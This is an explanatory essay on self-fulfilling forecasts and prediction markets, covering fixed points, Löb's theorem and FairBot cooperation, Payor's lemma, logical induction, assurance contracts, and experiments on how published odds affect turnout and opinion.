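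But knowing that a correct forecast exists doesn't help anyone find it. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) objects that the forecaster in the 1954 model must know the whole response function, including how far people will believe him. Suppose half of the helpers in the first town ignore the newspaper and go on assuming a 20% chance. Then r(p) is 0.25 + 0.25p, and the correct forecast is 33% instead of 40%. Palacio-Vera also describes Rothschild's 1964 extension, a model of farm prices in which an imperfect public forecast could keep the market from ever reaching equilibrium.

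A forecaster who faces the same situation many times can get around part of this problem. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that such a forecaster can learn forecasts that match the outcomes on average, without knowing the response function in advance and even if that function is discontinuous. The forecaster's error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. A school that predicts thousands of pupils' results every year could use such a method, but the charity may not be able to, because its bill might come up only once.

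Other critics doubt that a correct forecast usually exists. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that an otherwise well-behaved economy may have no statistically correct public prediction unless the prediction draws on a very narrow class of data. He modelled trade across a whole economy under uncertainty, which is a harder case than a single yes-or-no contract.

For a single contract, the more relevant objection is to the assumption that r is continuous. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* cites Henshel (1995) among those who think that continuous reactions describe society poorly, so the 1954 result rarely applies. A single donor either gives or doesn't, but if thousands of donors have different thresholds, a one-cent change in the price changes only a few decisions, and r is smooth for practical purposes. The objection matters when one person makes the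 decision, or when a whole crowd reacts at the same price. The effect then depends on whether r jumps up or down.

### More than one correct price

Suppose a city's wealthier residents will donate to a concert hall only if they think others will too, and they all look at the same prediction-market contract on whether the hall will open. If the contract trades at 50 cents or more, they donate, and the hall has a 90% chance of opening. Otherwise they don't, and the chance is 20%.

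This response has two fixed points. At 90 cents the donors give and the hall has a 90% chance, and at 20 cents they don't give and it has a 20% chance. Both are stable. If the price happens to move from 20 cents to 35, the hall's chance is still 20%, so traders have good reason to push the price back down. If it falls from 90 cents to 60, the chance is still 90%, so they have good reason to push it back up. But if the price falls from 90 cents to 45 and the donors act on it, the hall's chance drops to 20%.

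With a smooth response there is a third fixed point between two stable ones. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, to readers who decide whether to withdraw their savings after seeing the prediction. The response is

r(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

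which equals p at 10%, 60% and 90%. A forecast of 60% is correct, but it can't survive a small mistake. If the paper publishes 55%, the chance of a run is 53.8%, and repeated corrections take the forecast down to 10%. If it publishes 65%, the chance is 66.0%, and corrections take it up to 90%.

The slope of r at the fixed point explains the difference. If the slope is s and the forecast is off by a small amount d, the resulting probability is off by about s × d, so replacing the forecast with that probability multiplies the error by s. The error shrinks toward zero if s is between −1 and 1. It grows in the same direction if s is above 1, and grows while changing sign each time if s is below −1. In the bank example, the slope is 0.4 at 10%, 1.225 at 60% and 0.64 at 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues also note that r has exactly one fixed point if it never changes by more than a fixed fraction,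 smaller than one, of the change in p. Both swimming pools meet that condition, with a fraction of one half.

The slope depends on who is reacting. Palacio-Vera divides people into "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and drivers who avoid a road because they expect it to be busy are hermits. In his model, a group with a significant share of hermits has a stable equilibrium. A public forecast can then be right whenever a private one could be, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe it. When everyone is a tracker and believes the public forecast, it can come true even though the forecaster could not have made a correct private one. The forecaster's main problem in that case is getting people to believe the forecast.

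Accuracy doesn't show which fixed point is better. If the paper forecasts a run with a probability of 10% and the bank fails one time in ten, the forecast is perfectly calibrated, and so is a forecast of 90% if the bank fails nine times in ten. The Brier score is also the same for both, because the average squared error of a correct forecast p is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 in each case. For the concert hall, the errors are 0.16 at 20% and 0.09 at 90%, so the score favours the fixed point with the hall, but only because 90% is closer to certainty. It would favour 90% just as much if the contract were on the city's hospital closing.

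People who observe one fixed point also learn little about the other. If the hall trades at 20 cents, four in five such projects fail, and every donor who kept his money will think he judged correctly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this kind of stability to an echo chamber, because the data that a stable forecast produces never give anyone a reason to change it.

### When no price is correct

An upward jump, like the one at the concert hall, leaves at least one fixed point in place, but a downward jump can remove the only one. The charity's director creates a downward jump if she always treats a high price as safe. Suppose she campaigns when the bill trades below 70 cents and stays home otherwise, and traders know it. No price is then a fixed point. Below 70 cents, she will campaign and the bill has an 83% chance, so the price is too low. At 70 cents or above, she won't campaign and the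 chance is 50%, so the price is too high.

Askell illustrates the problem with Bob, a man who rebels against predictions. A machine can predict his actions with 99% accuracy as long as he doesn't see the prediction. If he sees it, he does anything with a predicted probability below 50% and refrains from anything else, so no forecast he sees can be right. Askell concludes that full information about a person may not be enough to predict him when he can see the prediction, but she doubts that this should worry anyone much.

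Randomising the forecast can make it correct again, at least on average. In the charity's case, a forecaster could publish 69.9% three times in five and 70.1% otherwise. The bill would then pass 83% of the time after the first forecast and 50% of the time after the second, which averages 70%, almost exactly the average forecast. Rounded to the nearest percentage point, both forecasts are 70% and look perfectly calibrated, but separating them by their decimals shows that the first is about 13 points too low and the second about 20 points too high.

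Perdomo uses a similar construction to show how little calibration can be worth. In his example the event's probability is one point above the forecast for forecasts up to 50%, and one point below it for higher ones. A forecaster who mixes 50% with a figure very slightly above it is calibrated in the same sense. But his average squared error is about 0.25, the worst that any forecast could produce here. Publishing either 0% or 100% would cut it to 0.01, since the event would then almost never or almost always happen. (A forecaster whose pay depends on accuracy may notice this too, which is a problem for any scheme that pays him.)

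The charity's jump also disappears if traders are unsure where it is. Suppose they know only that the director's threshold is between 60 and 80 cents, with every value equally likely. As the price rises through that range, the chance that she campaigns falls steadily from 100% to zero, and the bill's chance falls steadily from 83% to 50%. The price matches the bill's chance at about 69 cents. That price is correct given what traders know, although they will learn afterwards that the chance was either 83% or 50%.

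This fixed point has a slope of about −1.7, so full corrections move the forecast further from it. Starting from 70%, they give 67%, 72%, 63% and 78%, and end up swinging between 50% and 83%. A forecaster who closes only a quarter of the gap each time goes from 70% to 69.2% to 68.9%, and then settles. Treutlein and Hudson prove a general version of this in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. A forecaster who starts nearby and takes sufficiently small steps will converge if the slope is below 1, however steeply negative it is. A self-defeating response therefore needn't destabilise a price that moves gradually.

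### How traders push the price towards a fixed point

A prediction market relies on traders seeking profit to correct its price, and how much each can make depends on the gap between r(p) and p.

Suppose the contract on the first town's pool trades at 20 cents, and the response function gives the pool a 30% chance at that price. A trader who buys a few contracts hardly moves the price, so she can treat its effect on the townspeople as given. She pays 20 cents for something worth 30 on average. Other traders have the same incentive, and their buying raises the price. At 30 cents the contract is worth 35, so buying is still profitable, and it remains so until the price reaches 40. Above 40 cents the contract is worth less than its price, so traders gain by selling. If they understand the response well enough, they can move the price straight to 40 without waiting for the town to react to 20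 and then to 30.

This also partly answers Palacio-Vera's complaint that the forecaster has to know too much, because no trader needs to know the whole response function. Someone who knows only that the pool's chance is above 20% when the price is 20 cents has a reason to buy. When the price reaches 30 cents, someone else may know whether that is still too low.

The incentive to correct the price can be weak when the feedback is strongly self-fulfilling. In the first town, a price that is 10 cents too low offers an expected profit of only 5 cents, because the low price has discouraged people from helping. In the second town, the same error offers 15 cents. If trading costs 1 cent a contract, buying stops at 38 cents in the first town and just above 39 cents in the second. With r(p) = 0.04 + 0.9p, which also has its fixed point at 40%, buying would stop at 30 cents.

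Treutlein and Hudson use a simplified market to examine the assumption that traders are small. Each trader submits one probability and is paid according to a proper scoring rule. The market's forecast, p, is the average of these probabilities, weighted by each trader's share of the capital. If every share is small enough and the response function r is smooth, then in equilibrium every trader reports a probability close to r(p), and p is close to a fixed point of r. A trader with a large share may prefer to shift the outcome towards one that pays her better, and the market's forecast can then be wrong. The small traders would still report nearly the true probability, so their forecasts would be better than the market's. The model assumes that everyone knows the response function and forecasts only once, and Treutlein and Hudson don't show that an equilibrium always exists.

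Small traders also have no reason to move a market from one stable fixed point to another. If the concert hall contract trades at 20 cents, it is worth 20 cents, and it is still worth 20 when the price is 30 or 40. Someone who buys at 30 expects to lose 10 cents unless enough other people buy to push the price to the donors' threshold of 50. They would all make money if they bought together, but reasoning alone may not lead them to do so.

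## Löb's theorem and why its reasoning fails for market prices

The owner of a town's only cinema is retiring, and the residents have a month to buy it by selling 600 shares at $500 each. Shares are not refundable, so people are reluctant to buy one in a project that may fail, and they all watch a contract that pays $1 if the purchase goes through. Enough residents will buy shares if the contract trades at 90 cents or more, but not otherwise.

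One of the organisers argues that the purchase will succeed because everyone in town knows that enough people would join if the market showed 90%. By this reasoning, traders should price the contract at 90 cents or more, and residents will see that price and join.

She is wrong, because a price of zero followed by failure is consistent with everything she has said about the town. But her argument would be valid if "the market shows 90%" were replaced by "there is a proof". It would then be an application of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic that Martin Löb published in 1955.

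### The theorem and its proof

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference, precise enough for a computer to check every step of a proof. A standard example is Peano arithmetic, which deals with whole numbers. Statements and proofs can themselves be coded as numbers, so a system that can reason about numbers can also reason about its own proofs. Write □P for the statement that the system has a proof of P, and read the arrow → as "implies". For any system that includes Peano arithmetic, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, state the theorem as follows:

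if the system proves □P → P, then it proves P.

Löb's theorem is surprising because □P → P sounds like a harmless statement of trust in proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses the Riemann hypothesis, an unproven conjecture, as an example. Most people would grant that if the hypothesis has a proof, it is true. But a system that could prove this conditional could also prove the hypothesis itself, so if the hypothesis were false, the system would prove something false.

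Suppose P is the statement 0 = 1. Then □P → P means that the system never proves 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, any system that proves this also proves 0 = 1, so a consistent system can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about provability:

- If the system proves A, it also proves □A, because checking a proof is a calculation that the system can carry out.
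- The system proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B), because a proof of "A implies B" and a proof of A can be joined into a proof of B.
- The system proves □A → □□A, which is a version of the first fact stated inside the system.

The proof also uses a self-referential sentence Ψ, constructed with Gödel's methods, that is equivalent to □Ψ → P, or in words, "if this sentence is provable, then P". The proof then assumes that the system proves □P → P.

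1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Then the system can prove "if Ψ is provable, then P", since that is equivalent to Ψ. It can also prove that Ψ is provable. Joining the two proofs gives a proof of P. So □Ψ → □P.
2. By assumption, □P → P. Together with step 1, this gives □Ψ → P.
3. But □Ψ → P is equivalent to Ψ, so the system has now proved Ψ.
4. Since it has proved Ψ, it can prove □Ψ, and step 2 then gives P.

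### Programs that cooperate because they can prove it

The best-known application is to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Critch's version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

Barasz and colleagues let computer programs play this game after reading each other's code. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots play each other, each must prove that the other will cooperate before it does so itself, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection might seem equally possible.

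In fact they cooperate. Let A be the statement that the first program cooperates and B the statement that the second one does. The code of the programs guarantees that □A → B and □B → A. A proof of "A and B" would include a proof of each, so it would make both programs cooperate:

□(A and B) → (A and B).

By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "A and B", so both programs find a proof and cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev.

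FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements. Unlike earlier programs that cooperated only with exact copies of themselves, two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and in some cases even if they use different axioms.

These FairBots can search for a proof forever, which no real program can do. Critch therefore studied a FairBot that considers only proofs of up to k characters and defects if it finds none. He had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two such programs would do, and all of them got it wrong at first. They thought that because each program's decision depended on the other's, both searches would run out and both programs would defect.

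Critch's version of Löb's theorem shows that for large enough k the programs cooperate. Write □ₙP for "P has a proof of at most n characters", and let P(k) be a statement about the number k. If the system proves that

□_f(k) P(k) → P(k)

for all large k, then it proves P(k) for all k above some threshold. The length limit f(k) has to grow faster than the logarithm of k. (Just writing down the number k takes a number of characters roughly proportional to its logarithm.)

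The same reasoning can lead to defection as well as cooperation. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. When two copies with a large enough proof-length limit meet, each proves that the other will defect, so both defect, even though the program sounds more trusting than FairBot.

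They left open what would happen if this program played against the length-limited FairBot. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settles the question for a specific formal system. In that system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof always gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns one program into the other, so the two programs must choose opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. Duclaux and colleagues had a computer check this argument and their other results, including a new proof, using the bounded theorem, that FairBot cooperates with itself.

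Some pairings of programs remain unsettled. Sometimes a program cooperates only because its search for a proof failed, and an opponent can predict this only by proving that no such proof of up to k characters exists. Whether the opponent's proof would itself fit within k characters depends on an open problem in logic.

### What breaks when a price replaces a proof

For the cinema, let P be the statement that the purchase succeeds, and let □P now mean that the contract on P trades at 90 cents or more. Then □P → P is true, and everyone in town knows it. If Löb's theorem also held for prices, the organiser would be right that the purchase will succeed.

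But the contract has two fixed points, like the concert hall's. Here they are at 0 and 100 cents. If the contract trades at 0, the purchase fails and the price was correct, even though a price of 90 cents would have saved the cinema. The organiser has shown that a high price would be self-fulfilling, but she has given no reason to expect one.

Demski (2025), in *Comparing Payor & Löb*, gives a general reason why the theorem can't carry over. Under Löb's theorem, a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P" only when it can prove P itself. With probabilities, someone can be confident that her forecast is accurate and still give the event a low probability. A resident can likewise trust the market completely when it shows 0%.

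Suppose the exchange also lists a contract on Ψ, which is now the sentence "if the contract on this sentence trades at 90 cents or more, the purchase succeeds". The proof fails at step 1, which combined proofs of two statements. When the statements are only probable, the conclusion drawn from them can be less probable than either one.

Suppose that A and "A implies B" each have a probability of 90%, and imagine ten equally likely cases. A may be false in one of them, and B may be false there too. "A implies B" may be false in another, where A is true and B is false. B must be true in the other eight, so its probability is only guaranteed to be at least 80%. In general, if both statements have a probability of at least c, then B has a probability of at least 2c − 1. Demski (2023) shows this with a similar calculation in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma*.

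In step 1, the two statements are Ψ and the claim that Ψ trades at 90 cents or more. If both trade at 90 cents, the probability of the purchase is only guaranteed to be at least 80%, which is too low for the residents to buy shares. Lowering their threshold to 80% would not help, because □ would then mean "trades at 80 cents or more", both starting prices could be as low as 80 cents, and the guarantee would fall to 60%.

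Nothing would be lost if traders were certain of the price of Ψ, since combining probabilities of 90% and 100% still guarantees 90%. Anyone can look up a price, but traders can't always be certain of the price and have it be correct. If the purchase is certain to fail, for example, Ψ is true if it trades below 90 cents and false otherwise. This is a downward jump like the one the charity's director created, so no price of Ψ is correct if traders know that price exactly.

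Löb's theorem can handle probabilities if they are part of the statement being proved. In a version by Critch and colleagues, each program tries to prove that the other will cooperate with probability at least q. If it succeeds, it cooperates with probability q. When q is at least one half and the limit k on proof length is large, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which rises to q² if their random choices are independent. For q = 0.9, these figures are 80% and 81%. The programs still need a proof, though, so the result doesn't apply to the residents, who have only a price.

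Duclaux and colleagues also tried giving programs incomplete information about their opponents. One program cooperates if the possible opponents that would provably cooperate have a high enough total probability. Unlike FairBot, it can be exploited, because its actual opponent may not be one of them. In experiments with eight kinds of program, cooperation still generally increased as the programs had more information about each other.

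### Payor's lemma and its probabilistic versions

Payor's lemma, named after James Payor, can make programs cooperate without using a sentence that refers to itself:

if the system proves □(□P → P) → P, then it proves P.

A FairBot cooperates when it can prove that the other program will. For Payor's lemma, the programs follow a different policy, which Demski credits to Critch. Each cooperates if it knows that everyone would cooperate if everyone believed that everyone was cooperating. Kumar (2023), in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, gives the proof in six lines:

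1. P → (□P → P). If P is true, it is true whether or not it is provable.
2. □P → □(□P → P). By line 1, any proof of P can be extended to a proof of "□P → P".
3. □(□P → P) → P. This is the assumption.
4. □P → P. This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□P → P). The system has just proved line 4, so it can prove that line 4 is provable.
6. P. This follows from lines 3 and 5.

Demski noticed that this proof might still work when □ means "has a probability above c". Line 2 goes from P to "□P → P", which is true whenever P is, so its probability can't be lower than P's. This avoids the 10-point loss in Löb's proof. Demski's version assumes only that every provable statement has a probability of 1 and that if A provably implies B, then B is at least as probable as A.

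Demski wasn't sure that these innocent-looking assumptions were reasonable. They are consistent with each other, since both hold if every statement has probability 1, but giving every statement probability 1 is useless as a theory of belief. A better theory would also give probability 0 to anything the system can disprove. It would then have to deal with sentences such as "this sentence has a probability below 50%", and Demski did not know whether the combined rules would be consistent.

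Kumar tried to remove this doubt by using a system of Paul Christiano's that was known to be consistent. If a statement's probability in that system lies strictly between two numbers, the system assigns probability 1 to the claim that it does. But Kumar also assumed that a statement has a probability of 1 only if it is provable, and Demski replied in a comment that this is false.

His counterexample is the sentence "this sentence has a probability below 1". If the system assigned it a probability of 80%, the system would also assign a probability of 1 to the claim that the sentence's probability is below 1. That claim is the sentence itself, so its probability would have to be both 80% and 1, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out every other probability below 1. So the sentence has a probability of 1, although it is false and has no proof. Kumar later added a note calling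 the post's framing "somewhat confused", but stood by some of its core intuitions.

Even a sound probabilistic version of Löb's theorem would not help the organiser much. It would apply to residents who buy shares whenever the market is confident that "if the cinema contract trades at 90 cents or more, the purchase succeeds". In this logic, a conditional with a false first half counts as true. So if the contract trades at zero, the conditional is true, and traders who can see the price should be confident of it. The residents would then have to buy shares with the contract at zero. That would save the cinema, but only because their policy makes them buy even when the contract's price is low.

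### How logical induction prices a sentence about its own price

Ψ would have no stable price if traders knew its price exactly. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a way to price such sentences. It models the beliefs of someone uncertain about mathematics as prices in a market, where each contract pays $1 if a mathematical statement is true. The traders are reasonably fast computer programs. The prices form a "logical inductor" if no such program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

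A trader in this market submits a rule for how much it will buy or sell at each price. The rule must be continuous, so the amount can't jump as the price changes. Let P be a statement known to be false, such as 0 = 1. Then Ψ is true if it trades below 90 cents and false otherwise. Continuity prevents a trader from doing what it would like to do, which is buy 100 contracts at any price below 90 cents and sell 100 at any price from 90 up. It could instead buy 100 contracts at 89 cents, 50 at 89.5 and none at 90, and sell increasing amounts above that, up to 100 at 91 cents.

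At a price of 90 cents, this trader does not trade and makes no profit. If it submitted a steeper rule, there would still be a price near 90 cents at which it did not trade. With many traders and many statements, suitable prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which the 1954 papers used for public forecasts. If the market lists a new version of Ψ every day, referring to that day's price, the prices of these versions approach 90 cents.

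This also explains what happens to step 1 of Löb's proof. Since P is false, Ψ is equivalent to "this contract trades below 90 cents". If that has a price of about 90 cents, then "this contract trades at 90 cents or more" has a price of about 10 cents. This is so even on days when the contract in fact trades slightly above 90. Probabilities of 90% and 10% guarantee P a probability of only

0.9 + 0.1 − 1 = 0,

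so the argument gives no reason for P to have a high price. A logical inductor does learn its own prices accurately when they are not close to the threshold in question.

Logical induction does not determine which price the cinema contract should have. A statement that is true if it trades at 90 cents or more and false otherwise has the same two fixed points as the contract. Traders can't exploit either price, so the definition of a logical inductor doesn't favor either one.

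Logical induction also differs from an ordinary exchange in practical ways. Its guarantees apply in the long run, and the algorithm in the 2016 paper is far too slow to use. Traders on an exchange can also make trades whose size jumps at a particular price, which continuity forbids. For example, they can place an order to buy 100 contracts at up to 89 cents and none above that.

### Self-fulfilling beliefs in people

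Critch and colleagues repeat a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a cure that works only if the patient believes in it. Smullyan uses Löb's theorem to argue that the cure must work. His argument may hold for a patient who reasons like a formal system, but a real patient can doubt the cure and stay ill, which makes the doubt correct.

Critch and colleagues think that reasoning like Löb's may still help explain some self-fulfilling prophecies among people, and they list research on subjects from teachers' expectations to currency crises. But they say the theorems apply only to reasoners who can represent numbers and computable functions, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and reason about those derivations and the effort they take. They also quote Paul Krugman's warning that it is very hard to tell a crisis that need not have happened from one that reasonable worries made inevitable.

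Their most practical suggestion is a "cooperative affidavit" between two institutions that will each cooperate once they know the other will. The institutions could inspect each other's policies, culture and staff, and then sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. The prediction is circular, but the institutions' policies make it come true. Unlike a contract, the affidavit can't be enforced.

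Doing the same for the cinema would be hard, because hundreds of residents would have to know how all the others make decisions. The market price can't replace those inspections. A resident who sees a price of 90 cents learns what traders expect, but not what any of her neighbours will do when they see it too.

Demski uses Löb's theorem to describe how an agent might choose its actions. The agent arranges things so that believing in an outcome it wants would make that outcome happen. If it can prove this, it can conclude by Löb's theorem that the outcome will happen. It decides by looking for the best outcome it can bring about this way. For example, someone who decides to walk to work comes to believe that she will walk, and her belief is correct because she has decided to act on it.

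Demski admits that this is a "weird and spooky way" to describe looking for actions with good consequences. He also considers it fragile, because a slight difference between two agents' axioms can prevent them from cooperating, even if both are confident that both sets are sound. Barasz and colleagues found that FairBots can cooperate despite having different axioms, but their result requires both programs to accept a common core of reasoning. Demski is also especially concerned about the general procedure for making decisions.

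A commenter on Demski's post adds that an agent should do this only for outcomes it considers good, and calls it "harmful fatalism" to make a bad outcome happen because one believes in it. The commenter suggests reading □x loosely as "probably x", perhaps according to a prediction market. On that reading, residents who buy shares because the cinema will probably be saved are helping to bring about something they want. Depositors who empty their accounts because a bank will probably fail are engaging in harmful fatalism, since they help cause the failure they fear.

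The theory is most convincing for a person's beliefs about her own actions, because she can usually make them come true. A resident who is certain that the cinema will be saved can buy a share, but the organisers still have to sell the other 599.

### Assurance contracts

The residents don't need to agree on a prediction if they can make their payments conditional on one another. In an assurance contract, each resident makes a binding pledge to pay $500 if at least 600 people sign, and nobody pays if fewer do.

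Suppose that saving the cinema is worth $556 to a resident, and that her $500 is needed to save it. If q is the probability that enough others will join, buying a non-refundable share gives her an average gain of

556q − 500,

which is positive only if q is above about 90%. If she signs an assurance contract instead, she gains $56 when enough others sign and loses nothing when they don't. Her average gain is 56q, so signing is worthwhile even if she thinks the chance of success is only 1%.

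This also changes the prediction market. If residents sign regardless of the market price, and there is an 85% chance that enough of them will, the market contract is worth 85 cents at any price. The response function is flat, as it was for the farmer's rain. A price of zero is no longer self-fulfilling, and traders can profit by correcting it. The comment on Demski's post draws a similar comparison with Payor's lemma. Signing an assurance contract is an easier decision than donating unconditionally, and if everyone signs, the project gets its money.

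Assurance contracts still leave people reasons not to sign. A resident who expects 600 others to sign can save $500 by letting them pay. And if everyone expects the campaign to fail, people may not bother to sign, because they would neither lose nor gain anything by it. To deal with the second problem, the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed a "dominant assurance contract", in which the organiser pays signers a bonus if the campaign fails.

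Suppose the bonus is $10, and the organisers offer the contract to exactly 600 people, all of whom must sign. A resident who refuses gains nothing. If she signs, she gains $56 if the other 599 also sign, and $10 if any of them refuse. Signing is therefore better for her whatever she expects the others to do. But one person who does not value the cinema, or does not read the letter, can stop the purchase. If the organisers invite more people than they need, the purchase can go ahead despite some refusals, but residents again have a reason to let others pay.

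The pledges also have to be binding. If residents could withdraw after the 600th signature, each would have to guess how many others were about to withdraw, and they would go back to watching the market price.

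## Evidence on whether published odds change behaviour

The earlier examples assumed how people would react to a price. For a real contract, someone has to measure the slope of the response function, which is how many points the event's actual probability moves when the published price moves by one point.

Comparing prices with what people do afterwards won't show how much the published odds change behaviour, because the same news affects both. If a candidate performs badly in a debate, traders sell her contract and donors stop giving, but the donors might have stopped even without a market. *On Public Opinion Polls* describes the same difficulty for polls and turnout, since a candidate's qualities and platform affect both.

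In financial markets, too, it is hard to separate the effect of prices from the effect of the news that moved them, although Nechepurenko considers these markets the strongest case of prices changing behaviour. In April 2024, an unexpectedly high inflation figure lowered the market-implied probability of a June interest-rate cut from about 50% to 19.4% in a day. Companies that then changed their plans may have been reacting to the new probability, but the inflation figure alone gave them a reason to change.

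Election night in 2018 came closer to an experiment, because the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives. The price of a bet on a Republican win then rose above 50 cents on PredictIt, and yields on American government bonds rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) cites this as evidence that forecasts influence markets. But traders could see the same partial counts and may have made the same mistake on their own.

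A researcher can test whether forecasts change behaviour by showing people forecasts chosen at random. If those who see 90% then behave differently on average from those who see 60%, the forecast caused the difference. This is only part of how much a published price changes the probability of the outcome, which also depends on how many people see the price and how much their behaviour affects the outcome.

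### Voter turnout

Westwood and colleagues recruited 1,171 people for an online voting game with five rounds. The researchers gave each player $15 to start and randomly assigned them to one of two teams. Voting cost $1, and players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, players saw their team's chance of winning and its expected share of the vote, both of which the researchers had drawn at random.

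Players voted less when the forecast was further from 50%. A forecast 20 points away from 50% lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1), and one 40 points away lowered it by 6.9 points (3.6 to 10.2). Changes in the expected vote share had no detectable effect.

The players weren't simply maximising their winnings. Winning instead of losing was worth $4, so a $1 vote paid for itself only if it had more than a 25% chance of deciding the result, which could happen only very close to even odds. In a follow-up with 238 people, the forecast also had about the same effect whether players thought their group had 32 members or 512. Westwood and colleagues conclude that people rely on a rough sense of whether their vote might matter.

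Their other main experiment suggests why a probability might discourage people more than a vote share does. They described an imaginary Senate race to 4,151 people. Those who read that a candidate would get 55% of the vote expected her to get 56.5% on average. Others read the equivalent forecast, an 87% chance of winning, and expected her to get 64.6%. Some people apparently mistook the probability for a vote share. Fortune (2026) reports that American election officials are now discussing how to teach the public how market odds differ from polls and vote counts.

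In the imaginary race, about 93% of people said they would vote, whichever kind of forecast they saw. Westwood and colleagues put more weight on the game because voting in it cost money, whereas saying you would vote is free. But the game wasn't a real election either, and its players had no party loyalty or sense of civic duty towards their teams.

Even if the game's results carried over exactly to elections, lower turnout would not by itself change who wins. Suppose 60% of each candidate's supporters vote when the published odds are even. The odds then move to 90% for one candidate, and everyone becomes 6.9 percentage points less likely to vote. Turnout falls to 53.1% on both sides, and each candidate's share of the vote stays the same. Westwood and colleagues found no evidence that players reacted differently when their team was ahead than when it was behind.

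The odds can still change the result if one side's supporters see them more often. Westwood and colleagues found that the websites with probability forecasts in 2016 had left-leaning audiences, so Clinton's supporters may have seen more of them. Suppose a 90% forecast reaches 30% of the favourite's supporters but only 10% of her opponent's. Turnout would fall by about 2.1 points among her supporters and 0.7 points among her opponent's, cutting her lead by about 1.2 points, which is more than the margin by which Clinton lost each of Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin.

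If the favourite's final lead typically differs from the expected one by about 5 points, losing those 1.2 points lowers her chance of winning from 90% to about 85%. Raising the published odds from 50% to 90% therefore causes a 5-percentage-point drop in her chance, an average slope of about −0.12. The audience figures in this example are invented and may be too high for prediction markets. In a March 2026 survey of about 1,000 registered voters, Navigator Research (2026) found that few were hearing much about prediction markets.

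Field experiments with real voters mostly find smaller effects. *When Predictions Become News*, by the political scientist Andrew Hall, reviews several of them. After a Massachusetts legislative election ended in a tie, Enos and Fowler told some voters about the tie before the rerun, and turnout barely changed. Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2017) showed voters polls that made a race look close or not close. According to Hall, this changed what people believed about the race but hardly affected whether they voted. (Hall receives consulting income from a16z crypto, a venture capital company that has invested in Kalshi.)

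Westwood and colleagues point out that some of these experiments used postcards, which voters may never have read. They cite another experiment that found substantial effects among voters reached by telephone. They also cite a study of French overseas territories, where people used to vote after exit polls from the rest of the country had come out. It found that this timing lowered turnout by 12 percentage points. But an exit poll can leave very little doubt about who has won, much less than a market price of 80 cents does.

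Researchers also disagree about the direction of the effect. In laboratory elections run by Agranov, Goeree and colleagues (2012), participants were more likely to vote when they predicted a larger lead for their own side. If published odds create such predictions, a high price would increase turnout among the favourite's supporters and be self-fulfilling. But the participants made these predictions themselves, and optimistic people may be more likely to vote for other reasons.

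### Support for policies

A published number might also change what people want. Rothschild and Malhotra (2014), in *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies*, asked 234 Americans how likely they would be to vote for each of three policies in a referendum: withdrawing troops from Afghanistan, making more free trade agreements, and financing elections with public money. Later in the survey, participants read what percentage of Americans supported each policy, a figure chosen at random between 20% and 80%, and answered the question again.

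Reading that 80% of the public supported a policy, rather than 20%, raised people's own support by about 8 points on average. The effect was 13.5 points for free trade, on which many people had no firm opinion. The effects for the other two policies, about 6 and 4 points, were not statistically significant.

Rothschild and Malhotra write that polls can therefore produce "opinion cascades", but their estimate implies a weak one. Support rose 8 points in response to a 60-point difference, a slope of about 0.14. If a poll overstated support for a policy by 10 points and everyone read it, actual support would rise by about 1.4 points, and the next accurate poll would reveal most of the error. Even for free trade the slope was about 0.23, far below the 1 at which a small error would sustain itself.

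Other experiments on polls have had mixed results. LSE's *The problem of feedback loops* (2018) describes one in which people who saw a poll held much the same opinions as people who didn't. On vaccination, however, those who changed their idea of what others thought also tended to move towards the majority, which suggests a bandwagon effect. Toff's *Exploring the effects of polls on public opinion* (2018) presents further evidence that reports of public opinion can reinforce themselves under some conditions.

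The most relevant result for prediction markets comes from a working-paper version of Rothschild and Malhotra's study, *Are Polls and Probabilities Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*. Some participants saw the probability that a policy would pass instead of its level of public support. The polls changed people's attitudes, but the probabilities had no effect. The abstract gives no margin of error, so a small effect remains possible. A plausible reason for the difference is that a poll shows what other people want, while a probability may not, because a bill can be likely to pass even if most people dislike it.

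All of these experiments used polls or forecasts that the researchers supplied, so none measured the response to a live market price. Hall calls the evidence that prediction markets affect voters "scant".

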